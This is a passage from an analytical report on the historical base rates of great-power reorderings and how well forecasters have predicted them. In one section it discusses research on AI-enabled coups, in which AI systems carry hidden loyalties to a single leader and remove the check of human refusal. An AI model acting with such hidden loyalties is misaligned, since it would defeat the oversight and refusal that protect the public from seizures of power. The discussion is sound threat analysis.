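This record is consistent with either a 10 percent or a 50 percent chance of a hegemonic shift or collapse. But under the strict definitions, it is hard to argue that great powers almost never change sides, or that a collapse among them is close to impossible.

If anything, the interval is too narrow. It covers only sampling error, assuming that the eleven windows are independent and share one underlying rate. It leaves out uncertainty about the definitions, which alone can move the estimate from 27 to 64 percent.

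### The one earlier bipolar order

Most of those two centuries were multipolar, so they may be a poor guide to a bipolar order between the United States and China. The closest precedent is the Soviet-American order, which lasted 46 years, from 1945 to 1991.

One way to turn the historical count into a probability is to assume a constant hazard rate, which means that a bipolar order is as likely to end in its fortieth year, if it lasts that long, as in its fourth. One ending in 46 years gives a rate of 1/46, or 2.2 percent a year. The chance of an ending within twenty years is then 1 − e^(−20/46), or about 35 percent.

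That estimate leaves out the present bipolar order, whose years without an ending are also evidence. If it began around 2015, it has lasted about eleven years. Adding those gives 57 years of bipolarity with one ending, which lowers the estimate to 1 − e^(−20/57), or about 30 percent. The start date is open to dispute. If the order began in 2002, when China passed Lind's composite threshold, the figure is 25 percent, and if it began in 2019, it is 31 percent. If the world is still unipolar, there are no years to add to the 46 and no current bipolar order to forecast.

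These numbers come from a single case, so they are less reliable than their closeness to the others suggests. A bipolar order would have a one-in-forty chance of ending within 46 years if such orders lasted 1,800 years on average, and the same chance of surviving 46 years if they lasted 12.5 years on average. Across that range of averages, the chance of an ending within twenty years runs from about 1 percent to 80 percent.

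The choice of method also matters more with so little evidence. Given one ending in 57 years, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives 45 percent with the imaginary extra event they recommend for fixed periods, and 26 percent without it.

A planner could widen the class to every kind of order since the Second World War. Two have ended since 1945, the bipolar one in 1991 and the unipolar one with China's rise. Two endings in 81 years gives a 39 percent chance of another ending within twenty years. The end of the multipolar order in 1945 should not be counted as a third, which would raise the figure to 52 percent. The period starts in 1945 because that order ended then, so the sample was certain to include its ending, which therefore provides no evidence about the rate. Sevilla and Erdil recommend leaving out the first event whenever it fixes the starting date.

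### Crises that produce several reorderings at once

The strict rates are 18 percent for a hegemonic shift, 27 percent for a collapse and 64 percent for an alliance reversal. Each strict hegemonic shift came with a collapse, so both happened in 2 of the 11 windows, or 18 percent. Multiplying their rates as if the two events were independent would give only about 5 percent. Assuming independence would also put the chance of at least one of them at about 40 percent, when the actual rate was 27 percent.

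Changes in the great-power order cluster because they share causes. The largest came in three short bursts, 1914–1923, 1939–1949 and 1989–1991. Those bursts cover 24 of the 220 years (11 percent) but contain all four strict collapses and both strict hegemonic shifts. Losses of great-power status also cluster. *Conceptual and Operational Rules for Major Powers* reproduces the standard list, which includes seven such losses since 1895, all between 1917 and 1945.

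The mechanism is easy to follow in the First World War. The war wore out Russia and Austria-Hungary until both broke apart. It also made Italy valuable as an ally. *The Entente Realigns Italy, 1915* describes how Britain and its partners had to outbid Italy's existing allies to bring it into the war on their side, which would not have happened without the war. Germany's defeat in 1945 was a collapse that helped create a bipolar system. It also left the United States looking for allies against the Soviet Union, its former partner, and it found them in West Germany and Japan. In 1991 the collapse of the Soviet Union was itself the hegemonic shift.

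Regime changes bunch together too. *From Shocks to Waves* (Gunitsky 2014) finds that abrupt shifts of power among the leading states shaped the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism. Rising powers imposed their systems by force or spread them through trade and patronage, and other countries copied whoever seemed to be winning. *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues 2019), a discussion of Gunitsky's later book on the subject, raises the possibility that the causation also runs the other way, since the Soviet Union's domestic breakdown helped to produce the shift of power. In either direction, the events are linked and shouldn't be counted as separate draws.

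Clustering also makes it hard to say how many events there were. Three crises in 220 years gives a twenty-year probability of 24 percent. Counting the four collapses separately gives 30 percent, and adding the two hegemonic shifts makes six events and 42 percent. Some historians see the two world wars as one long conflict, which would leave two crises and lower the figure to 17 percent. Counting crises is better because Austria-Hungary's collapse, one year after Russia's, is not new evidence about how often great powers fall in ordinary times.

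Counting by windows avoids some of this trouble. The Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024) counts a country that has lost most or all of its territory in a war as still existing only if its government keeps at least 100,000 troops in active combat. Belgium and Serbia met this threshold in the First World War, but the Free French did not until they helped liberate Paris in 1944. If France's fall counted as a collapse by this rule, the number of collapses would rise from four to five, and the Poisson estimate from 30 to 37 percent. The window count would stay at 3 of 11, because Germany's collapse already fills 1940–1959.

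Clustering probably matters to planners in its own right. The average risk of 24 or 27 percent per window combines long stretches of lower risk with a few of far higher risk. When one part of the order breaks down, other parts often do too.

### Counting the same collapse twenty times

Eleven fixed windows is a small sample. Rolling windows, with a new one starting every year (1800–1819, 1801–1820, and so on to 2000–2019), make the sample look bigger by giving 201 overlapping windows.

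Of the rolling windows, 61 (30 percent) contain a strict hegemonic shift or collapse, and 148 (74 percent) contain a strict reordering of any kind. Both shares are close to the fixed-window figures of 27 and 73 percent. This is a useful check because rolling windows average over every possible boundary, so the analyst cannot pick a starting date to suit the answer.

The overlapping windows add no new history. The Soviet collapse of 1991 appears in twenty of them, from the one that starts in 1972 to the one that starts in 1991. Treating all 201 windows as independent observations would narrow the 95 percent interval for the probability of a shift or collapse to roughly 24 to 37 percent. But the evidence is still the same three crises, so the interval of 6 to 61 percent still applies.

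Listing the events by year shows the gaps between them, which the fixed windows hide. No strict reordering has occurred in the 35 years since the end of the Soviet Union. Only one gap since 1800 was longer, the 46 years between 1813 and 1859. An observer who took those 46 years as proof of stability would then have lived through four reversals in 23 years, starting with the war between France and Austria.

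### Definitions that settle the answer in advance

On the broad definition, all eleven windows contain an alliance reversal, so the base rate is 100 percent. That rate can't help anyone tell a dangerous period from a safe one, because it is the same for the calmest decades of the nineteenth century as for the 1940s. The definition also puts Georgia's break with Russia in the same category as the German invasion of the Soviet Union.

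Tetlock and colleagues wanted to ask their forecasters about events that were neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible, so they chose subjects with a rate of change between 5 and 25 percent over 25 years. They also point out that it is easy to lower a rate by adding cases where change is unlikely. Of the 40 possible border changes they asked about, 9 happened, or 23 percent. If they had asked about 200, including Iceland and Fiji, the same nine changes would have been less than 5 percent.

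The probability depends on which events scholars count as turning points. Gunitsky's book lists four "hegemonic shocks" in the twentieth century: the two world wars, the Great Depression and the end of the Cold War. At that rate, the chance of at least one in twenty years is 55 percent. Kyle Lascurettes, one of the roundtable's reviewers, was at first skeptical about including the Depression because Germany never overtook the United States in the 1930s. Without it, the chance is 45 percent. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online calls 1871, when Prussia completed the unification of Germany, a turning point in Europe's international order. Adding 1871 would raise the strict count of shifts and collapses from 3 windows to 4, or 36 percent.

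The rate also depends on the starting date. In *Twentieth Century Benchmark Dates in International Relations*, Buzan and George Lawson argue for treating the last two centuries together, because the main issues of twentieth-century politics grew out of changes that began in the nineteenth. Starting in 1900 instead would leave six windows, three with a strict shift or collapse, for a rate of 50 percent.

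Each of these definitions suits a different question. For a treaty between two named governments, it is reasonable to ask whether either country will break up. Great powers had a strict collapse in 4 of 72 country-windows, or about 6 percent. The formula for cumulative risk also works across countries, so the chance that at least one of two countries collapses in twenty years is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^2, or 11 percent. Including the doubtful cases and the Ottoman and Qing empires raises it to 22 percent. Both figures assume that the two countries' risks of collapse are independent and that each is as likely to collapse as the average great power since 1800.

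## Whether the past two centuries are a fair guide to the next twenty years

The estimate of a 24 percent chance of a great-power crisis within twenty years holds only if 2020–2039 belongs in the same reference class as the eleven twenty-year windows before it. Some critics think the old rates are too high for a world with nuclear weapons, aging populations and two very strong leading states. Others think AI could make the old rates useless by speeding up change or stopping it.

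### The reference-class problem

The Victorian logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. These two statistics give opposite answers about whether John Smith, who is English and has consumption, should move there, and they include no rule for choosing between them. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that no major theory of probability avoids this problem, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief.

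The standard advice, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that still has reliable statistics. For John Smith, that would be English people with consumption who moved to Madeira. For the great-power order, narrowing the class quickly leaves too few cases. There have been only eleven twenty-year windows since 1800, the years from 1945 to 2019 fill fewer than four, and only one bipolar order has ended.

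Forecasters often call starting from past frequencies the "outside view". In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recommended dropping the term because people had stretched it far beyond its original meaning and could easily abuse it. A forecaster can pick the set of past cases that gives the answer they want and then present the result as neutral. If the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from each other, the comparison is only an analogy.

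By that check, the next twenty years look fairly ordinary apart from AI. The eleven windows already run from Napoleon's cavalry to nuclear submarines, and, AI aside, the world changed much more between 1800 and 2000 than between 2000 and 2026.

### Nuclear weapons and the Soviet exception

In Engelsberg Ideas' *Future proof*, the historian Francis Gavin notes that the international system has usually been remade after a great-power war, as in 1815, 1918 and 1945. The exception is 1989–1991. Nuclear weapons make such wars much less attractive, because neither side can expect to gain once each can absorb an attack and still destroy the other.

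Cliff Kupchan, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, expects a "Cold Peace" between the United States and China, with most of the competition in economics (*Bipolarity is Back*, 2022). He thinks a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is very unlikely, and he puts the risk of war between the two powers at very low in the near term and low in the medium term. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) also expects nuclear deterrence to leave room for a peaceful shift of power, and cites the end of the Cold War as a precedent. It doesn't rule out a large war over Taiwan, but doubts that this would become a major war between the United States and China.

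If nuclear weapons have ended great-power war completely, the crises of 1917–1918 and 1945 are irrelevant, leaving only the Soviet collapse. One crisis in 220 years gives a 9 percent chance of another within twenty years, which is about the lowest estimate the nuclear argument can support.

But if the years before 1945 are a poor guide to the nuclear age, they shouldn't be in the denominator either. One crisis in the 81 years since 1945 implies a 22 percent chance of at least one in a twenty-year period, compared with 24 percent for 1800–1945, which had two crises in 146 years. So the rate of great-power crises barely fell after 1945, although their cause changed.

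One crisis since 1945 is too few to show whether the yearly rate has changed. If the rate had stayed the same, the chance of exactly one crisis since then would be 37 percent. If nuclear weapons had halved the rate, the chance would be 32 percent, and if they had cut it by three quarters, it would be 21 percent. The choice among these rates depends mostly on how likely one thinks another internal collapse is.

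Nuclear weapons have not stopped alliance reversals. The Soviet Union and China both had them when their troops fought on the Ussuri River in 1969. Kupchan argues that reversals matter less in a bipolar system, because the two leading states rely mainly on their own strength. Under multipolarity, a single defection could be dangerous. He traces the rival alliances of 1914 partly to Germany's decision in 1890 to let a secret treaty with Russia lapse. The Cold War supports his argument, since China moved from Moscow's side toward Washington's and the system stayed bipolar. This is one more reason to give the 64 percent rate of alliance reversals little weight here.

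### Whether war has declined since 1945

Wars are far more common than great-power crises, so they give statisticians a more direct way to test whether the world changed in 1945. But war deaths are extremely uneven, which makes the test difficult. The median interstate war since 1823 killed 7,900 soldiers in battle, while the Second World War killed more than 16 million.

Lewis Fry Richardson found in the 1940s that war sizes follow a power law, a distribution with many small values and a few enormous ones. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates this by imagining that American heights followed a power law with the same average as today. Most people would be 17 centimeters tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking down a line of these people would pass long runs of tiny ones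 and could wrongly conclude that there were no giants left.

In a 2018 study that his chapter presents, Clauset, a computer scientist, tested whether the decades since 1945 are such a run. He used the 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003 in the Correlates of War data. He kept the year each war began but drew its size at random from the 95 recorded sizes, and repeated this many times. This produced simulated histories in which the odds of a war being large did not change in 1945. He then counted the wars in each history that were large, which he defined as having at least 26,625 battle deaths.

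| Period | Large wars | Average gap | Chance of a run like this if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years | 11% |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years | 62% |

Most of the simulated histories contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the real postwar peace. Clauset estimated that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. He also put the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War at 43 percent per century, or about 11 percent in twenty years if the risk is spread evenly.

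Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State, reached a similar conclusion from the same data source in *Only the Dead* (2019). According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he found no long-term decline in how often wars happen or how deadly they are, except that states started conflicts less often after the Cold War. He also found that small wars are as likely as ever to become big ones. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) has since examined deaths year by year for 1946–2008. In its data, civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, but wars between states do not.

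Critics question both the data and the statistical power of the tests. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, points out that the Correlates of War list of wars uses the project's narrow definition of a state for the years before 1920. The list has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the nineteenth century look far more peaceful than it was. The paper instead uses Project Mars, a dataset of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. At the pre-1950 rate, the expected number of wars between 1951 and 2011 is about 82. There were 49, and the chance of so few at that rate is below one in 10,000.

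The evidence for a slowdown weakens as the wars get bigger. For wars above the median size, Spagat and colleagues found 28 where the old rate predicted about 40, a shortfall that would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time. For the largest quarter, they found no good evidence of a slowdown in raw numbers, though adjusting deaths for world population strengthens the case for one. They showed that their test would usually miss a 30 percent slowdown even for wars above the median size.

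Other studies have tried to date the change. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) puts it at 1950, although *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) finds that 1939 and 1965 are also likely. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) finds changes in the early to mid-nineteenth century, on either side of the world wars, and around the end of the Cold War. *Pi-Change* (2026), a newer method, recovers two dominant breaks in the data, but it was set up beforehand to expect breaks in 1914 and 1939.

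Wars in general seem to have become less frequent since 1950, but nobody can yet tell whether the largest ones have. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, cites as a warning the Victorian historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who took Britain's nearly forty years of peace before the Crimean War as a sign that war was dying out.

This debate is only indirectly relevant to how often the great-power order changes. Most of the wars in these datasets did not involve two great powers, and a test on battle deaths would not detect the Soviet collapse. Clauset says he can rule out a dramatic change after 1945 but not a smaller one, and Spagat and colleagues' results suggest that a fairly large change could go undetected in his data. The tests show that a long absence of great-power war is weak evidence that such wars are over, so anyone who thinks they are over has to rely on the logic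 of deterrence.

### Aging populations and the end of rising powers

Beckley (2025), in *The Stagnant Order and the End of Rising Powers*, argues that the main cause of past changes in the great-power order no longer operates. He counts five new great powers between 1850 and 1949 and only one since, China, which he thinks may be the last. Industrialization once let a few states expand their wealth, populations and armies together, much faster than their neighbors. Now, he says, productivity growth in the leading economies is close to zero, the populations of most industrialized countries are shrinking, and cheap weapons make conquered territory very hard to hold.

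The demographic forecast is the most reliable part of this, because nearly everyone who will be working in twenty years is already alive. Beckley expects China to lose about 240 million working-age adults over 25 years, roughly a quarter of the total, while the United States gains about 8 million. He adds that aging countries can no longer recover from a disaster as Germany did after 1918.

His economic evidence is less secure. China's GDP fell from 70 to 64 percent of America's between 2020 and 2024, but those are dollar figures, and American prices rose much faster than Chinese ones. After inflation, China's economy grew faster than America's on official figures. Such trends can also reverse within a decade, which makes them weak evidence that a two-century pattern has ended. Russia's GDP relative to America's quadrupled in the 2000s and then fell by about a third in the 2010s.

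If Beckley is right, though, a third state is less likely to join the top two, which helps a plan built on two powers. He sees little hope for India, the obvious candidate, where nearly 90 percent of young people lack essential literacy and numeracy. But the order also changes when a great power falls. The Soviet Union was stagnating in the 1980s, and Beckley says its economy rotted from within.

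He also doesn't expect stagnation to be calm. In an April 2026 interview with Tufts Now, he said that some declining powers strike while they still can. He gave Russia as an example and feared that China might be another. Since he thinks China has peaked, his forecast implies American primacy rather than a lasting balance between two equals, provided that American politics doesn't get in the way.

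### How secure the top two places are

Kupchan and Lind make the better case for expecting two powers. Kupchan points to America's financial system, currency and capacity to innovate, and to China's savings and ability to direct resources. In 2020 China spent more than three times as much on defense as India, the next largest power on his list.

Lind put China's composite score at 36 percent of the American one in 2023. If that ratio fell by 3 percent every year for twenty years, it would still be about 20 percent, above the median of 15 percent for past great powers. Slow decline alone is therefore very unlikely to remove China from the top rank by 2039.

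Kupchan concedes that a Soviet-style breakup is possible in either the United States or China, though unlikely in the coming decades, and Lind's forecast for China comes with the condition "barring domestic political upheaval". The size of the Soviet economy gave little warning of the Soviet collapse. Gavin observes that few people in 1980 would have predicted that within forty years the Soviet Union would be gone and China would be in a position to lead.

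The risk may, however, be lower than the historical 6 percent per country, because the United States and China are both richer per person than any great power was when it collapsed, and poor countries are much more prone to state failure than rich ones. How much lower is a guess, since the record has only four strict collapses.

### Could AI speed up a reordering?

AI is the most likely reason that the past two centuries would be a poor guide to the next twenty years. Historians can show how earlier technologies shifted power between states, but claims about sudden leads and AI-assisted coups rest on theoretical models and reasoning, because no state has yet had the kind of AI they describe.

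In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a state's rise depends more on how widely a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, spreads through its economy than on whether it dominates the newest industries. The usual theory is that states rise by dominating those industries and collecting the profits. Spreading a technology widely depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

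His cases are the three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead of everyone by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, but computers spread faster through the American economy, and Japan never overtook the United States. These changes took decades. If AI follows the same path, a lead of a few months in the best models would do little to change the ranking of states by 2039.

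Three cases are a small sample, and in all of them people had to learn to use the new machines. Advanced AI might do some of that work itself, by writing the software and redesigning the processes that slow adoption now. Beckley expects the gains to come slowly. He reports that most economists expect AI to add about one percentage point to annual growth, while some forecasts put global growth at 30 percent a year. He cites a McKinsey survey in which roughly 80 percent of firms using generative AI saw no material effect on profits. AI has become far more capable since he wrote, but he argued that large productivity gains may take decades even if AI keeps advancing, because economies have to reorganize around new tools.

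Tom Davidson's *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025) is at the fast end of the range. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. When economies grow at the same steady rate, each keeps its share of world output. Davidson argues that once AI can replace human workers, a larger economy could increase its share, because it could build more AI and robots and so grow faster than smaller economies.

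If larger economies grow faster, a leader can pull far ahead of its rival without a war or embargo. Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and the leader grows at 10 percent a year to begin with. A rival that starts at 70 percent of the leader's size then grows at 7 percent. The rival falls to 54 percent of the leader's size after five years, 32 percent after eight, and 19 percent after nine. The formula gives the leader infinite output in the tenth year, so no real economy could follow it for long.

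The model also leaves out the ability of countries that are behind to copy the leader's technology, which is largely how Germany, Japan and China rose. A leader could stay ahead only if it kept its AI from spreading or if growth was so fast that copying took too long. He and colleagues expect AI to spread and give companies and other nonstate groups more power, and they think a decisive offensive breakthrough held by one state is unlikely in the near term. That is also a judgment, based partly on a comparison with the internet. If they are wrong, and one state gains the means to destroy another's nuclear forces in a first strike, the main reason for expecting fewer great-power wars would disappear.

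AI could also destabilize a leading state from within. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove a common obstacle to coups, which is that they normally need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. AI systems that could do those people's jobs might be loyal to one leader, openly or through hidden instructions, or a small group might have sole access to the most powerful systems. The historical part of this argument is solid, since coups do fail when troops refuse orders. Whether AI would remove that obstacle depends on how much authority governments give AI systems and who oversees them.

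In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take power and save the Soviet Union, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup failed within three days, and the Soviet Union dissolved by the end of the year. If the plotters had commanded a force of machines that obeyed orders, they might have won, and the Soviet Union might have lasted longer.

### Could AI freeze the order in place?

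The same technology that makes a coup easier could make a regime harder to overthrow from below. Some evidence suggests this is already happening on a small scale. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later protests. This evidence is stronger than any for AI-assisted coups, but it concerns local protest, whereas the Soviet Union fell mainly because its own elites stopped defending it.

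Frontier AI might also favor the states that already lead, because it needs enormous amounts of money, chips and electricity. If its benefits go mostly to the United States and China, India will find it harder to become a third pole, and the two-power order will last longer than historical rates imply. But Davidson's model predicts that the gap between the two leaders would also widen, so AI could keep both countries ahead of everyone else and still end the balance between them.

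## How well forecasters have predicted changes in world order

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people who study world politics what would happen over the next 25 years. In 2022, he and his colleagues could check the answers. Very few other political forecasts are numerical, cover such a long period and can be scored.

### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

The 1988 round had 13 forecasters and covered only the spread of nuclear weapons. The 1997 round had 34 and also covered borders. For each country or pair of countries, forecasters gave the chance of a change within 5, 10 and 25 years, choosing from eleven values between 0 and 1. A nuclear change meant that a country declared itself a nuclear power and tested a weapon. A border change meant a successful secession or a redrawn frontier, whether by war or by negotiation. In 1997, 11 of the 34 forecasters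 counted as experts on proliferation and 9 as experts on borders, based on how they described their own work. The rest were well-educated generalists.

Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A 90 percent forecast scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if the event happens and 0.9², or 0.81, if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 percent always scores 0.25.

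They also scored two mechanical rules for comparison. One always predicts no change, and the other always predicts the observed frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Average Brier score | Experts | Generalists | Always the true frequency | Always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, all periods | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
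| Borders, all periods | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Over 25 years, nuclear status changed in 5 of 42 cases (12 percent), counting Pakistan and North Korea twice because both rounds asked about them. Borders changed in 9 of 40 cases (23 percent).

The proliferation experts did very well. For the 25-year period, they gave an average chance of 72 percent to the countries that went nuclear and 9 percent to those that didn't, compared with 52 and 13 percent for the generalists. The border experts did no better than the generalists. They gave the borders that changed an average chance of 37 percent, compared with the generalists' 41 percent, and both groups gave the borders that didn't change 14 percent. So forecasters could tell which borders were more likely to change, but on average they thought that even the ones that did change probably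 wouldn't.

Both groups also underestimated the likelihood of border change overall. Their 25-year forecasts averaged about 20 percent, compared with an actual rate of 23 percent, and their five-year forecasts averaged about 7 percent, compared with 10 percent. These errors are small, and Tetlock and colleagues consider only the five-year one statistically significant.

The study has obvious weaknesses, most of which the paper lists. It included only nine border experts. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and the scale had nothing between 0 and 10 percent, so 65 percent of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also concede that they asked easy questions "in a placid period of history".

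Some forecasters may have scored better because the period was calm. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11 percent, and the other forecasters put it at 18 percent. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if somebody had. The years from 1997 to 2022 also had no great-power crisis like those of 1917–1918, 1945 and 1991, so the study can't show whether forecasters would have predicted one.

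### Why 23 percent is not the world's rate of border change

Tetlock and colleagues listed only places where an attentive newspaper reader could see or plausibly imagine a territorial dispute or secession. Most of the world's borders are far more secure than the ones they listed, and all nine changes were in northeast Africa, the former Soviet Union or the former Yugoslavia.

The coding is also open to dispute. The nine cases leave out East Timor, which broke away from Indonesia in 1999, and the river islands that Russia handed over to China in 2008, although secession from Indonesia and the Russian-Chinese border were both on the list. Counting them would raise the rate to 28 percent. But the nine also include a secession from Ethiopia, even though Eritrea had already left in 1993.

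The list included a secession from Russia and a change between China and Taiwan. Neither happened, so the 23 percent comes entirely from events that did not change the ranking of the great powers.

### Why border experts had no advantage

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, replies to three political scientists' comments on the study and adopts an explanation from one of them, Daniel Treisman. "Meliorism" is the paper's name for the view that long-range forecasting can work to some degree. Treisman argued that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are moderately regular, because anyone can forecast events with very regular causes and nobody can forecast them when every case is different. A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs certain materials, certain skills and a government willing to put up with sanctions, and a specialist can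 check for each of these. Borders change for many unrelated reasons, and hardly anyone is an expert on secession in both Sri Lanka and Canada.

To test this, the reply used the area under the curve, which is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where a change happened than to one where it didn't. A score of 0.5 is pure guessing. The proliferation experts scored 0.98 for the five-year period and 0.97 for 25 years. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 for five years to 0.75 for 25, which is still well above guessing but means that one pair in four is ranked the wrong way round.

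Poast's *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* (2023) offers a slightly different explanation, that laypeople underestimate how hard it is to build a nuclear weapon but can understand a border conflict without much technical training. The study covered only two topics, so the data can't distinguish his explanation from Treisman's.

Changes in the great-power order look much more like border changes than like nuclear proliferation. There have been only four strict great-power collapses since 1800, and their causes ranged from conquest to internal breakdown. A specialist's confidence that China or the United States will hold together therefore deserves less weight than their knowledge might suggest. Averaging many people's forecasts is more promising. In Tetlock's data, averages beat most of the individual forecasters, and averaging helped most on 25-year forecasts.

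### Missed collapses and rises that never came

Most experts did not expect the Soviet Union to collapse. Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) described its economic troubles at length but judged that it was not close to collapse. The few who foresaw the end were usually wrong about how it would come. Andrei Amalrik, a Soviet dissident, asked in a 1969 essay whether the country would survive until 1984, and he expected a war with China to destroy it. The French historian Hélène Carrère d'Encausse argued in 1978 that the growing Muslim population of Central Asia would pull the union apart, but the Central Asian republics were among the last to leave.

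Poast thinks scholars have spent too much time on this failure and should look at forecasts made as the Cold War was ending. In 1990 John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale violence. The main Western and Central European powers have stayed at peace, but Mearsheimer's first footnote said that his argument assumed NATO would dissolve, and NATO expanded instead. Poast concludes that the forecast was quite accurate, which is too generous because a forecast hasn't been tested if its condition was never met. Still, he is right that "if NATO dissolves, expect trouble" is more useful to a government than a bare probability of war.

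In the 1980s many people also expected Japan to rise further than it did. Ezra Vogel's *Japan as Number One* (1979) was a bestseller in Japan. Japanese GDP, at market exchange rates, climbed to about 70 percent of American GDP by 1995, but is now about a seventh. George Friedman, who later wrote the exercise about six summers twenty years apart, published *The Coming War with Japan* with Meredith LeBard in 1991.

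Friedman's later forecasts had the same problem. *The Next 100 Years* predicted that China would fragment and Russia would collapse by the 2020s, and that Japan, Turkey and Poland would become the rising powers. It correctly predicted that Russia would first push back into its former territory. In 2015 Stratfor, the firm he founded, forecast that the Russian Federation was unlikely to survive the next ten years in its current form. It survived, and with three years of the 2020s left, the Chinese state shows no sign of breaking up. Friedman was probably right that the world of the 2020s would look very different from the world of 2000. But planners who expect change still don't know which change to prepare for, and those who relied on his forecasts would have prepared for the wrong one.

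Forecasts that the Chinese Communist Party will lose power have a similar record. Gordon Chang's *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001) predicted that the party would fall within about ten years, and when that period was nearly over Chang moved the date to 2012. David Shambaugh, a more cautious scholar, wrote in 2015 that the endgame of Communist rule had begun, but he gave no date, so nobody can score the forecast.

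Economists have had trouble even with a much narrower question, which is when China's GDP will pass America's at market exchange rates.

| Year of forecast | Forecaster | China passes the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Goldman Sachs | Around 2040 |
| 2007 | Goldman Sachs | 2027 |
| 2012 | US National Intelligence Council | A few years before 2030 |
| Before 2020 | Bloomberg Economics | Early 2030s |
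| 2022 | Goldman Sachs | Around 2035 |
| 2023 | Bloomberg Economics | Mid-2040s |
| 2026 | Atlantic Council economists | 2041, if 2025 growth rates continue |

In *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), a report on the Atlantic Council's yearly survey of experts, Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin describe the more recent revisions. In 2019 the International Monetary Fund expected China to grow by 5.5 percent in 2024 and the United States by 1.6 percent. China actually grew by 5.0 percent and the United States by 2.8 percent.

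These errors, half a point for one country and about one point for the other, move the date when China's GDP would match America's by nearly a decade. China's GDP was 64 percent of America's in 2024. If prices and exchange rates held steady, China would catch up in about 12 years at the growth rates the IMF expected, but in about 21 years at the actual rates.

### The Global Trends reports

The US government had long-range forecasters until 2025. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, published a report called *Global Trends* about every four years from 1997. Each one looked 15 to 20 years ahead.

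Some passages in the reports anticipated later events impressively well. The 2004 edition compared the coming rise of China and India to the rise of Germany in the nineteenth century and the United States in the twentieth. It was right about China, though India is still far behind. One of its fictional scenarios described a new caliphate, and the Islamic State proclaimed one ten years later. The 2008 edition described a pandemic that could begin in a crowded part of China or Southeast Asia before 2025, most likely caused by bird flu but possibly by a coronavirus like SARS. Paul Pillar, a retired CIA analyst, also credits the reports with foreseeing the growth of migration, in a column reposted on QOSHE as *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*.

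Other passages now look wrong. The 2008 edition said that the international system would be "almost unrecognizable by 2025", but the United States still has the strongest military, NATO still exists and the Security Council has the same five permanent members. It also said the dollar might decline to first among equals. The dollar is still on one side of 89 percent of foreign-exchange trades, according to figures that Aylward and colleagues include.

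The council's outlook also changed with the mood in Washington. In 2004 it expected American dominance to continue. Four years later, after the Iraq war and during a financial crisis, it expected a multipolar world. If the evidence about 2025 had really changed that much in four years, the council could hardly have known much about 2025 when it wrote either report.

The series is hard to grade overall because most of its forecasts were scenarios without probabilities. This was deliberate, since the aim was to get officials thinking about possibilities. But a reader can always find one scenario that resembles what happened, and a Brier score can't be calculated without probabilities.

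The series ended in August 2025, when Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the reports. The closure was part of a plan to cut the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) from nearly 2,000 employees to about 1,300. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) quotes her letter to staff accusing the group of "injecting partisan priorities into intelligence projects". An ODNI fact sheet on the cuts describes the group's main job as producing the report every four years.

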